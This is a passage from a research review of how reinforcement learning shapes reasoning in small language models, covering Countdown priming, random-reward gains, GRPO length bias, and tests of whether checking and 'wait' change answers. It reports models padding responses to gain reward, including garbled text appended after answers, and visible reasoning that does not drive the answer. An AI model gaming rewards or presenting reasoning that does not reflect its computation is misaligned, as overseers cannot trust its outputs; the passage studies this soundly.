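Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models of about three billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, to play the number game Countdown. The player must combine three or four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires little knowledge but a lot of search. A player can write 7,680 expressions using each of four numbers once, though many are equivalent, and each is easy to check.

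Qwen and Llama went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for correct formatting. They started with similarly low scores. Qwen's responses became longer and more accurate from about step 30, and it finished at about 60% accuracy, compared with about 30% for Llama. Qwen already checked its work and backtracked more than Llama before training, and it did both more often as its accuracy rose. Llama did little of either throughout.

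Llama and Qwen come from different companies and differ in much besides their habits, so the team then gave Llama the habits it lacked. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet play 1,200 games while using specified behaviours. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of these transcripts, a step they call priming, and repeated the reinforcement learning. One set of transcripts contained only backtracking. Others combined it with verification, setting subgoals or working backwards from the target, and one set contained all four behaviours. After priming, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning, and in some cases more.

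Longer responses alone did not have this effect. The team primed other copies with an empty chain of thought, or with placeholder text as long as the real transcripts, and these copies finished at about 30–35%. But these controls aren't neutral, because teaching a model to write filler or nothing may discourage it from reasoning at all. Qwen stopped exploring the four behaviours after priming with empty chains. A fairer control would use equally long solutions that work straight through to the answer without checking.

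The team also primed Llama with transcripts that contained all four behaviours but reached wrong answers, and it did just as well. It would be a mistake to conclude that correctness doesn't matter, because the reinforcement learning that followed still rewarded correct answers. An unsuccessful search can also contain perfectly good checks. An invented transcript for the game above might run:

> 25 + 30 = 55, 55 − 3 = 52, and 52 / 4 = 13, which is too low. Try 30 − 25 = 5, then 5 × 4 = 20, and 20 + 3 = 23. Still too low.

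The arithmetic and both verdicts are correct. A model that imitates this learns to compare a candidate with the target and try another. The reward can then strengthen the attempts in which this leads to a solution.

When Llama was primed with all four habits, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common, and subgoals and working backwards less common. It seems to have selected among the habits. By contrast, the planted "wait" that disappeared in Kou and colleagues' experiment probably marked no real corrections. However, subgoals and working backwards each survived in copies of Llama where backtracking was the only other planted habit. So whether reinforcement learning preserves a habit seems to depend on which other habits the model has.

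To test whether priming on Countdown transcripts had simply taught Llama to play Countdown, Gandhi and colleagues made new priming data from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. A larger Qwen model sorted the pages by whether they contained the four behaviours and rewrote them as questions, thoughts and answers. This produced two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the behaviours and one with very few. Llama trained on the rich set went on to match Qwen at Countdown, while the copy trained on the other set improved only a little. The second set is a better control than placeholder text because it contained as much maths as the rich set, in the same format. However, the behaviours were infrequent in the original pages, and the rewriting instructions for the rich set explicitly asked for them, so that set contained them more densely than anything a model would normally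 read.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues on the same Llama model suggests that habits are not all it lacked. They measured its average score on five maths benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning:

| Starting point | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| With further training on mathematical text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| With further training on questions joined to their answers as well | 0.1% | 20.7% |

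Nobody had selected this extra text for backtracking, so knowledge and familiarity with the format seem to matter a great deal on ordinary maths problems. Gandhi and colleagues' evidence that a model needs the right habits is strongest for a game whose solutions are hard to find and easy to check, the kind of problem where retrying should help most.

The source of the habits may matter too. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200,000 long solutions each. The first copy learned from solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model. The second learned from solutions that the team assembled by prompting models to carry out set actions, including reflection. Reinforcement learning then improved the first copy from 21.8% to 25.2% on TheoremQA, a set of questions about applying theorems,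 and left the second at 21.0%. Reflecting at a prescribed step may be less useful than reflecting in response to the work so far. But different models wrote the two sets of solutions, which could also explain the difference, and the gains on MATH-500 were similar, at 5.3 points for the first copy and 4.2 for the second.

### Rewards that ignore the right answer

None of these experiments shows that correctness did the selecting, because every copy received a reward for correct answers. That requires training the same model with a different reward, as the first of the five tests proposed. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the results were surprising. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose as follows:

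| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among the model's own attempts | 27.1 |
| A correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Correct formatting | 13.8 |

Assigning rewards at random produced nearly three-quarters of the 29-point gain that came from rewarding correct answers. If the effects simply add, information about which answers were right accounts for only about 8 of those points. So even a large improvement during training doesn't establish that whatever changed was reinforced because it led to correct answers.

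A better prompt can produce a gain of similar size in this model. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it solved 69.0% of MATH-500 without a template, 61.6% after four worked examples and 50.6% with the usual Qwen template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in recent reinforcement learning papers against official ones, and put *Spurious Rewards* first on their list. They argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat prompting alone. So random rewards may mostly have helped the model settle into a way of answering that it already had.

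*Spurious Rewards* claims gains from uninformative rewards only for certain models, including some in the Qwen2.5 family. Many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero used this family, and their results are poor evidence about the effect of rewarding correct answers unless they include a copy of the model trained with uninformative rewards.

### How random rewards can improve a model

On average, a random reward should not push a model in any direction. In the earlier example, six of the 16 attempts included a check, and when correct answers were rewarded, the advantages of those six added up to about +3.5. If a random half of the attempts is rewarded instead, every advantage is +1 or −1. The total for the six is then zero on average, although in a single group it will typically be off by about 2. Over 100 such groups, the correctness reward would give checking a total of about +350, while the random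 rewards would mostly cancel, leaving perhaps 20 in one direction or the other. Random rewards therefore make a model drift, and a consistent improvement requires something that biases the drift.

*Spurious Rewards* proposes that the bias comes from GRPO's clipping rule. Under a common setting, the rule stops pushing up a token's probability once it has risen by 20% within an update. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise only to 1.2%. For a token at 90%, the cap would be 108%, so the rule never stops it from rising. Over many random rewards, this could make already common habits more common. Yeo and colleagues note one strong habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that might be amplified this way. It often writes Python code while solving maths problems, although nothing runs the code and the model has to make up the output.

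*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects the clipping explanation. It argues that an accurate model produces fewer wrong attempts that could be rewarded by chance, so random rewards damage it less. This explains why a strong model would lose less than a weak one, but it is less obvious why the strong model would improve.

Memorisation is another possibility. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results to contamination, meaning that the model's training text already contained the test problems. Almost any further training might then prompt the model to recall the answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for this switch to memorised answers inside the network. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include questions that the model had improved at for some other reason.

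Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided most of this problem in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by generating new arithmetic problems. They used them to train checkpoints of OLMo-2, the open model whose early checkpoints could already correct some mistakes when prompted. Neither correct nor random rewards helped checkpoints from early in pretraining much. For checkpoints from later in pretraining, rewarding correct answers worked, but random rewards still had little effect. For checkpoints from after mid-training began, random rewards also produced large gains in some runs.

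The middle stage is the best evidence here that correctness can drive the selection, because the same model improved when the reward carried information about the answers and barely improved when it didn't. Contamination can't easily explain the last stage, because the problems were new.

Mao and colleagues also trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same stored attempts with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the attempts came from the later checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained an average of 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. Since both learned from identical material, the difference must lie in the models. This is evidence against the idea that random rewards help strong models only because their attempts contain fewer errors.

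Some of the most striking figures in the paper are less reliable. When the attempts came from the earlier checkpoint, the best run raised the later checkpoint's score from 13.5% to 80.0%. The average gain over all 16 runs was only 4.5 points, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Choosing the best run by its test score also uses the correct answers, even if training did not. A single run shows where random drift can lead, but is weak evidence of where it usually leads. The average of 13.7 points is more reliable, because it would still be about 11.7 without its best run.

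Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The training apparently strengthened a general way of responding to maths prompts, which the model could use on real problems.

These results all measure accuracy, which can rise without more checking or backtracking. They still weaken any argument that a change in behaviour during training shows selection for correctness. The Qwen models are especially poor evidence of such selection because they often checked their work from the start. Mistral-Small-24B went from almost no checking to checking in half its responses, which is harder to attribute to drift. Training a second copy of that model on random rewards would show whether the rise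 depends on rewarding correct answers. The same test would work for the primed Llama, because a copy trained on random rewards should not consistently come to favour backtracking over working backwards unless something other than the reward causes it.

### When longer attempts stop paying

Yeo and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, then trained them with a reward that gave only 1 point for each correct answer. Responses grew until many hit the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and the extra length lowered accuracy. The share of unfinished attempts eventually levelled off, presumably because an attempt without an answer earns nothing, but accuracy had already begun to fall by then.

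The team stabilized response length and accuracy by making the reward depend on length as well as correctness. Short correct responses received a higher reward than long ones, and long wrong responses received a smaller penalty than short ones. This encourages a model to answer quickly when it is likely to be right and to keep working when it is not. When the team instead gave longer correct responses a higher reward, length grew explosively.

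Responses also became longer when the reward for a right answer was lower relative to the reward for a wrong one. Yeo and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion learned in training. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, submitting an answer gains points on average only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, the threshold is 80%. Developers can therefore make a model deliberate longer by penalizing wrong answers more, without rewarding deliberation itself.

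With enough training, the model began to lengthen its attempts at hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, so it was probably exploring fewer approaches while writing more. Penalizing repeated phrases made responses shorter and more accurate.

Switching strategies after a failure is useful, but in another of their experiments the model did it too often. Some algorithms apply a discount factor, γ, which gives a token *n* places before the end of an attempt only γⁿ of the credit. Every token gets full credit when γ = 1, but a token 500 places from the end gets less than 1% when γ = 0.99. When the team lowered γ for the correctness reward, the model branched more often and quickly gave up on approaches that didn't lead straight to an answer, including some that only needed more time. Its accuracy fell. The team suspects that the early steps of a good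 approach received too little credit.

Yeo and colleagues also ran zero RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but words such as "recheck", "retry" and "alternatively" did not become noticeably more common. Responses got shorter, then longer again, but never exceeded their original length. As they lengthened, the model's predictions moved back toward those of the base model, so the team suspects that the penalty for departing from the base model was restoring the original length. Someone who saw only the later part of the run might have mistaken this recovery for the emergence of longer reasoning.

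### How the loss affects length

The loss can also change the length of responses, even when the reward does not depend on it. The original GRPO formula, in *DeepSeekMath*, divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. Liu and colleagues point out that this makes the penalty per token for a wrong answer smaller when the response is longer. For example, a penalty of 0.58 comes to about 0.0012 per token over 500 tokens and 0.00012 per token over 5,000.

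Suppose an attempt will fail whatever the model writes next. The decision to stop at 500 tokens receives ten times the penalty of the decision to carry on to 5,000. Training therefore favours carrying on with an attempt that cannot succeed. Without the division, both decisions would receive the full penalty of 0.58, and on average training would favour neither.

Among correct responses, the bias favours shorter ones. An advantage of 1.73 comes to 0.0035 per token over 500 tokens but only 0.00035 over 5,000. This need not offset the bias towards longer wrong responses, because a correct solution can be shortened only so far, while a wrong one can grow until it reaches the length limit.

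Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with standard GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a version that corrects GRPO's length bias. Responses grew longer under both while the reward was rising. Once progress slowed, they kept growing only under standard GRPO. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO was about as accurate, and its wrong answers were much shorter. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the length bias may not explain the whole difference.

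Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not contain it. The five included OpenRLHF, which Yeo and colleagues used, and verl, which Gandhi and colleagues used. Some of the growth in length that both teams observed may therefore come from the code. Their comparisons between copies are more reliable, because the copies generally shared the same code.

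It is less clear that the bias affected R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may explain part of the growth in R1-Zero's responses, but the formula that Guo and colleagues print in *DeepSeek-R1* has no division by length. That formula might be a simplification of what DeepSeek actually ran. Either way, Liu and colleagues' own measurements make the bias an unlikely main cause. They compared responses to MATH problems from DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero, excluding those cut off by the length limit:

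| Responses | Base model, average characters | R1-Zero, average characters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 |

Correct and incorrect responses both became about eight times as long, whereas the bias alone should have shortened the correct ones. Harder problems that only R1-Zero could solve may explain some of the growth in correct responses, but probably not all of it.

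Tang and colleagues found almost the opposite when they tested both kinds of loss for Ring-Zero on their 104-billion-parameter model. Responses grew longer when the loss was summed over tokens, and stayed about the same length when that sum was divided by response length. They explain that with a summed loss, longer correct responses accumulate a stronger signal. But longer wrong responses also accumulate a stronger signal in the other direction, so this explanation works only if longer attempts tend to succeed more often.

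That condition may explain why the two teams got different results. Dividing by length makes hopeless attempts longer, but it also reduces the influence of problems that need long attempts, where extra work often earns a reward. A small model on competition problems probably writes many long failures, so the first effect could matter more. Tang and colleagues started with a much larger model that wrote short responses, and they raised its length limit during training. That model probably had more to gain from longer work, and dividing by length would have weakened the incentive to do it. This is a guess, because the two teams also used different rewards and clipping rules. Testing both losses with the same model on easy and hard problems would show whether it is right.

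Tang and colleagues found that clipping rules that let the probability of unlikely tokens rise faster increased reward and length sooner than standard GRPO, but made training less stable. This fits the earlier argument about frequency, because a rule that limits this rise makes a rare behaviour spread even more slowly.

### Longer answers to problems already solved

Longer responses are weak evidence of useful persistence, because responses often grow even when the model has nothing left to solve. Tang and colleagues tracked simple questions that their model already answered correctly at the first attempt, and found that its responses kept getting longer as training continued. They call this "length inertia" and think the model learned that writing more was a safer way to get reward.

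The way GRPO works suggests a slightly different explanation. Questions that a model always answers correctly have no effect on training, so the longer responses to them must have come from training on other, harder questions. The model had learned to write more in general, even on problems where one pass was enough. Selection can produce this habit without the model distinguishing which problems need it.

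Similarly, raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but increased the reward only marginally. In another test, a loosely written format rule allowed the model to add garbled text after its answer, and responses quickly grew longer with no change in reward. Requiring each response to end after the answer fixed the problem.

Extra length is not always wasted. The finished Ring-Zero model's scores on AIME 2025 at its three length settings show where the additional text helped:

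| Setting | Average tokens | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 64.0% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 88.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.0% |

Going from the low to the medium setting added about 5,700 tokens and 24 points, while going from medium to high added about 12,700 tokens and 3 points. The low setting was limited to 4,000 tokens during training, so part of the first gain may come from having room to finish a solution. The rest could come from checking, trying other methods or just working in smaller steps, which can't be distinguished by token count.

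## Whether checking and backtracking change the answer

Training can make a model check its work more often without the checks improving its answers. The model might check mainly when it is already right, or notice an error and fail to fix it. Researchers have studied whether responses that contain reflection tend to be correct, whether the model reflects more after an error than after a sound step, and whether accuracy falls when the reflection is removed. Their findings look inconsistent at first.

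### Reflection and accuracy in the same responses

Liu and colleagues took the MATH questions on which R1-Zero had reflected in at least one of eight attempts. They sampled 100 responses to each question and compared the accuracy of responses with and without self-reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without.

This is roughly what would happen if reflection were unrelated to accuracy, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated. R1-Zero probably solves some of these questions every time. On those questions, both groups score 100%, so they count as showing no improvement even if reflection helps on others. The comparison is also noisy. If 10 of the 100 responses contain reflection and the model is right half the time, chance alone will typically shift the difference by about 17 percentage points.

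*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) analyses more than a million responses from three small models, collected at checkpoints during GRPO training. GPT-4o labelled the responses in which the model changed its strategy partway through. These shifts appeared in about 6% of responses and did not become more common with training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model the paper studied most, responses with a shift were right 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for the rest.

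The gap looks enormous, but it depends heavily on combining three very different tasks:

| Task | Responses with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crossword clues | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Maths (MATH-500) | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour (a sliding-block puzzle) | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

About 83% of all the shifts occurred on Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved, with or without a shift. The combined figures therefore partly reflect how often the model shifted on this task. Without Rush Hour, those figures would be about 15% and 28%.

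Differences in difficulty can have the same effect within maths. Suppose that reflection raises accuracy from 90% to 95% on easy problems and from 20% to 30% on hard ones, and that the model reflects in 10% of its attempts at easy problems and 60% of its attempts at hard ones. With equal numbers of attempts at each, responses with reflection would be right 39% of the time and responses without it 68%, so reflection would look harmful overall even though it helps on both kinds of problem.

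d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro allow for this by comparing attempts at the same problem. The gap in maths then shrinks from 18.4 points to 8.3, so more than half of it came from the model changing strategy on harder problems. They conclude that the shifts are symptoms of instability and not a way of correcting errors. But attempts at the same problem also differ from one another. One may contain an early slip that another avoids, and if the model changes course mainly after slips, the attempts with a shift will be worse even if every shift helps.

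Some of the study's other figures conflict, which makes them hard to use. The rate of shifts in DeepSeek-R1 is given as at most 0.25% in one place and as 4.96% in another. For crosswords, responses with a shift are 10.5 points ahead of those without one in one analysis and 6.2 points behind in another, though both apparently use the same 83,200 responses. Training also raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy in maths only from 31% to 35%, so the results may not apply to a model like R1-Zero, which improved far more.

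d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also looked for "aha moments" in a stricter sense. They required that all earlier checkpoints had failed on a problem and had rarely changed strategy on it, and that at the current checkpoint, responses with a shift did better than responses overall. Such moments were very rare even under lenient thresholds. That is good evidence against sudden insight in these models. It has less to do with whether checking is useful, because the definition excludes any problem that the model had already begun to solve.

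### Planted errors

Researchers can tell much more easily whether a model responds to errors if they place the errors themselves. Kou and colleagues did this with OLMo-3, the open model in which "wait" first became common during mid-training. For each problem, they wrote some correct steps, then made a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within two sentences.

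| | Base model | After zero RL |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after a planted error (hits) | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after correct steps (false alarms) | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Hits alone would not show that the model had become better at noticing errors. A model that wrote "wait" after every step would have a hit rate of 100%. Kou and colleagues therefore use two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people detect something from how readily they report it:

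d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. After training, *z* is 0.63 for the hit rate and −0.66 for the false-alarm rate, which gives a d′ of 1.29. A d′ of zero would mean the model wrote "wait" equally often after errors and correct steps. The criterion, *c*, falls as the model becomes more likely to write "wait" after both errors and correct steps.

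Training made the model write "wait" more readily, but it also made the model better at distinguishing errors from sound work. If the model had only become readier to write the word, a hit rate of 73.7% would have come with a false-alarm rate of about 45% instead of 25.4%. Before running the test, Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors as it became more frequent.

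The test covers only one training run, and only arithmetic errors that were inserted rather than made by the model. It records whether the model wrote "wait", not whether it fixed anything. The improvement also did not appear in every model. When any word that signals revision counts, d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09 during zero RL. In two OLMo models that had learned from worked examples before reinforcement learning, it rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in one and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the other.

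Even so, comparing responses with and without "wait" can be badly misleading. Suppose that half of a model's attempts contain an error, and that it writes "wait" at the trained model's rates. About 74% of the attempts with "wait" will then contain an error, compared with 26% of the others. Suppose also that reconsidering raises the chance of recovering from an error from 10% to 40%, and that attempts without an error succeed 90% of the time, with or without "wait". Attempts with "wait" will be right 53% of the time and attempts without it 69%. The word looks harmful because the model writes it more often in attempts that contain an error. So the 8-point difference that remains in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's comparison is not good evidence that changing strategy lowers accuracy.

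### Deciding what counts as a revision

Noticing an error helps only if the model then revises its work, and revision is hard to measure. Kou and colleagues inserted "Wait," after correct steps to see whether the word itself would make the model revise them, and inserted "Next," at the same places for comparison. A language model judged the continuations. At the end of training, the judge found revisions after 20.8% of the "Wait," insertions and 5.5% of the "Next," insertions. For the base model, the figures were 11.7% and 5.0%.

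This suggests that "Wait," gained influence on what the model does next. But the steps were correct, so a real revision would usually replace a right value with a wrong one. Only 0.3% of the revisions after "Wait," did this at the end of training. Most of the others must have been milder, such as going over the step again. When human experts labelled 40 of the continuations, the judge had found only 27% of the revisions they saw and had flagged 6% of the continuations where they saw none. Kou and colleagues also tried a program that looked for changed numbers, but a second language model confirmed only 5 of 50 changes the program found. They call the experiment inconclusive.

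Errors of this size matter most for rare behaviours. If 5% of continuations contained a revision, a judge with these error rates would flag about 7% of them, and only about a fifth of those would actually contain one. Comparing the accuracy of flagged and unflagged continuations would then mostly mean comparing continuations without revision to one another.

Some disagreements are about definitions rather than mistakes. Liu and colleagues describe a response to a question asking for the greatest multiple of 3 below 500 that is also a multiple of 4. The model considers 496, finds that it isn't a multiple of 3, and moves down to 492, which is. GPT-4o-mini labeled this self-reflection, which Liu and colleagues count as a false positive because the model is just searching. But the model tests a candidate and rejects it, which researchers count as checking when a model plays Countdown.

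The GPT-4o labels that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used are better than these examples might suggest. Their agreement with a majority of human labellers scored 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But a shift counted only if the response also contained an explicit cue such as "wait" or "actually", so a response that changed method without such a cue would be classed as having no shift.

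### Reconsidering a finished answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) avoids labels by tracking the answer itself. It finds each point where a reasoning model reaches a candidate answer and compares the first candidate with later ones. It calls a reflection "confirmatory" if the answer stays the same, whether right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% of reflections corrected a wrong answer. The models also reflected more on easier problems, much as OLMo-3 wrote "wait" most often on grade-school questions.

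The figure could be as low as 2% even if a model corrected every wrong first answer, because it depends on how many reflections there are and how many first answers are wrong. Suppose a model's first answer is right on 90 of 100 problems, and it reflects five times after each first answer. If it corrected all ten errors, only 10 of its 500 reflections would be corrective, or 2%. Comparing the accuracy of first and final answers is more informative. Kang and colleagues did this too, and concluded that most of the performance comes from the first try.

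The first try can include a lot of backtracking. In the earlier rectangle problem, the model drops two guesses and switches to algebra before it states any area. Kang and colleagues' method would count all of this as part of the first try. Only the final test of sides 5 and 12 would count as a reflection, and it would be confirmatory. So their result is good evidence that models waste effort after reaching an answer, but it doesn't show how much the earlier checking and backtracking helped.

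d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested what happens when someone else prompts the reconsideration. After Qwen2.5-1.5B had answered a maths problem, they asked it again with a cue telling it to wait, reconsider and think step by step. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. They present this as a success for triggered reflection, in contrast to the shifts that the model made unprompted.

The gain is real, but it doesn't show that the model could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Over 320,000 pairs of responses, 50,574 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. Because the model had far more wrong answers to begin with, these come to 23.3% of the wrong answers and 22.8% of the right ones. The second pass overturned a right answer almost as readily as it repaired a wrong one. If the same rates held for a model that was already right 90% of the time, a second pass would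 lower its accuracy by about 18 points. (A stronger model would presumably abandon fewer right answers.)

A fresh attempt with no cue would also turn some wrong answers right, but it should turn about as many right answers wrong. The second pass did better than that. The cue may have prompted useful reconsideration, or it may just have led the model to work in smaller steps. All three cues that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared told the model to reconsider, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. Asking again with a neutral phrase would be a better control.

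OLMo-3's responses to planted errors suggest a checker that is better at telling right work from wrong. Suppose it started again whenever it wrote "wait" and accepted its work otherwise. It would then accept right work about 1.5 times as often as wrong work before training, and about 2.8 times as often after. According to the retry formula, a model that is right on 40% of single tries would reach about 50% with the pre-training checker and 65% with the post-training one. This estimate is generous, because a planted arithmetic slip is easier to catch than a misunderstanding of the problem, which the model is likely to repeat when it checks.

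### Taking away the words or the reasoning

In 2025, Chenlong Wang and colleagues directly tested whether reflection helps by preventing it. Their method, NoWait, sets the probability of 17 words, including "wait", to zero while a model is writing. According to Kou and colleagues, this reduced performance only slightly in models trained by reinforcement learning.

However, a model can check its work while hardly ever writing "wait", as Mistral-Small-24B did. If a model prevented from writing "wait" still substitutes its answer back into the equation, its accuracy will hold up because it is still checking. Stable accuracy without such words is therefore good evidence that the model doesn't need them, but weak evidence about whether checking affects the answer.

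Another way is to cut the reasoning short. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, make a model answer after only the first *k* tokens of its chain of thought, for every *k* up to the full length *T*. At each point they record p_k, the probability that the model gives to the answer it reached with its full reasoning. Their measure of causal importance is

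CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS stands for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are the same. If the model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.9 before writing any reasoning, and still gives it 0.9 at the end, the measure is zero. If the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 halfway through, the measure is about 0.27 (with logarithms to base 2).

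Yu and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle tasks, with a reward for the final answer. Causal importance, a measure of how much the reasoning affects the answer, fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and finished below 0.1 on 18. On those 18, the model had more or less settled on its answer before it began to reason. They also measured whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone, and this measure fell on 17 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

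They then trained models to answer the same puzzles without reasoning. On the tasks where both measures had ended up low, these models did as well as the models that reasoned, or better. This is the best evidence here that a reward for correct answers can improve a model's answers while its visible reasoning contributes nothing to them. In one task, rearranging a matrix, the visible reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate steps.

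But training made the reasoning more important on some tasks, including Countdown, where the model has to search for a solution. Reasoning stopped affecting the answer mostly on puzzles that the model could learn to answer directly, where backtracking is of little use.

The measure also doesn't distinguish useless checking from checking that could catch errors. If a model settles on its answer after 500 tokens and rechecks it for another 4,500, the rechecking adds nothing to the sum and lowers the average. This is reasonable if the rechecking is only a habit, but the same kind of check might catch an error in another response. To find out whether checking is useful, researchers have to remove it across many attempts, including those that contain errors.

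*Reasoning Theater*, a 2026 paper by Siddharth Boppana and colleagues, examines the model's internal activity instead of cutting its text short. It uses probes, simple classifiers that estimate the model's current belief from that activity. Kou and colleagues cite it as finding that turning points in the text, such as "wait", come where the probes register a change of belief. That would connect the turning points to changes inside the model, but the belief may have changed before the model wrote "wait", in which case writing the word didn't cause the change.

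### Disabling a check inside a model

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) disabled the check itself. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen base model on Countdown, using R1-Zero's recipe. Its responses became so regular that the researchers could predict where each check would appear. The model wrote one combination after another and marked each as "(this works)" or as a miss, such as "(not 28)" when the target was 28.

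The researchers suspected that the model was comparing each result with the target number in the prompt. Language models use components called attention heads to bring forward information from earlier text, and this model has 576 of them. When the model reached a correct solution, 33 of the heads directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target. The researchers switched off these 33 heads on 300 problems that the model had originally solved and verified. The model then almost always failed to identify its solution as correct and kept writing. Switching off just three of the 33 had nearly the same effect. As a control, the researchers also switched off randomly chosen heads.

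In this model, then, the check determines what happens next. Without the check, the model can find the answer and keep going. Lee and colleagues also pushed the model's internal state in the direction associated with success, which made it write that it had found a solution when it hadn't.

The check is very narrow, though. In one example from the paper, the model has to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40. It first calculates 40 − 14 − 20 as −10, marks this as "not 28" and moves on. The correct result is 6. The model compared its result with the target but missed the arithmetic error. The error did no harm here, but the same comparison would have accepted a wrong combination if the model had miscalculated it as 28.

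Lee and colleagues found similar components in the base model, before reinforcement learning, when they showed it five worked examples of the game. Switching off the 33 heads also disrupted the base model's checks, but switching off the three heads had less effect than in the trained model. This suggests that training strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads, which agrees with the evidence that base models can correct some errors when prompted.

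The check was harder to disable in a larger model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. With several hundred attention heads disabled, the model would usually mark a correct solution as wrong and then correct itself, writing that 68 − 11 + 5 is 62 and so works after all. It apparently had more than one way of checking. Lee and colleagues also point out that most problems don't state the answer, so a model solving them has no target number to check against.

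### Why the results seem to conflict

The finding that most reflections confirm what the model already had is compatible with the finding that models respond to errors, because correct steps can far outnumber errors. If one step in twenty contains an error, and a model writes "wait" after 73.7% of errors and 25.4% of correct steps, then only about 13% of its "wait"s will follow an error, even though it is nearly three times as likely to write one after an error as after a correct step.

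The results of the removal experiments conflict more. Suppressing "wait" has little effect, whereas disabling three attention heads stops a model from finishing at all. This is partly because the first experiment removes a word and the second removes a comparison. The tasks probably matter too. In Countdown, a model has to recognise a solution among many failures, so it can't succeed without checking. In many maths problems, it can follow a derivation to a correct answer without checking anything. Yu and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation.

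The missing experiment is to remove the checking itself, not just the words that signal it, from a large model trained like R1-Zero, and then measure the model's accuracy on maths problems of varying difficulty. If checking helps the model correct wrong answers, as its defenders think, accuracy should fall most on problems where the first approach often fails but an answer is easy to test, and hardly at all on problems the model solves immediately.

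There is even less evidence about whether models change their methods after a failure. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for changes of strategy but did not establish that the earlier strategy had failed. Kou and colleagues knew exactly where the errors were, but recorded only whether certain words followed them. Lee and colleagues' model drops each failed combination and tries another, although trying combinations is its only method.

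## Tests of how long and how consistently models persist

A model that keeps writing may be getting closer to an answer, or it may just have learned to write at length. To tell the difference, researchers have given models problems that are too hard for them, problems with no answer, and the same problem many times. The most relevant of the five tests here are the third, that the model changes its method after a failure, and the fourth, that it still does so when the obstacle is unlike those in its training. Most of the models in these experiments also learned from example reasoning or have undisclosed training, so the results describe reasoning models in general, not zero RL models in particular.

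### Switching too soon

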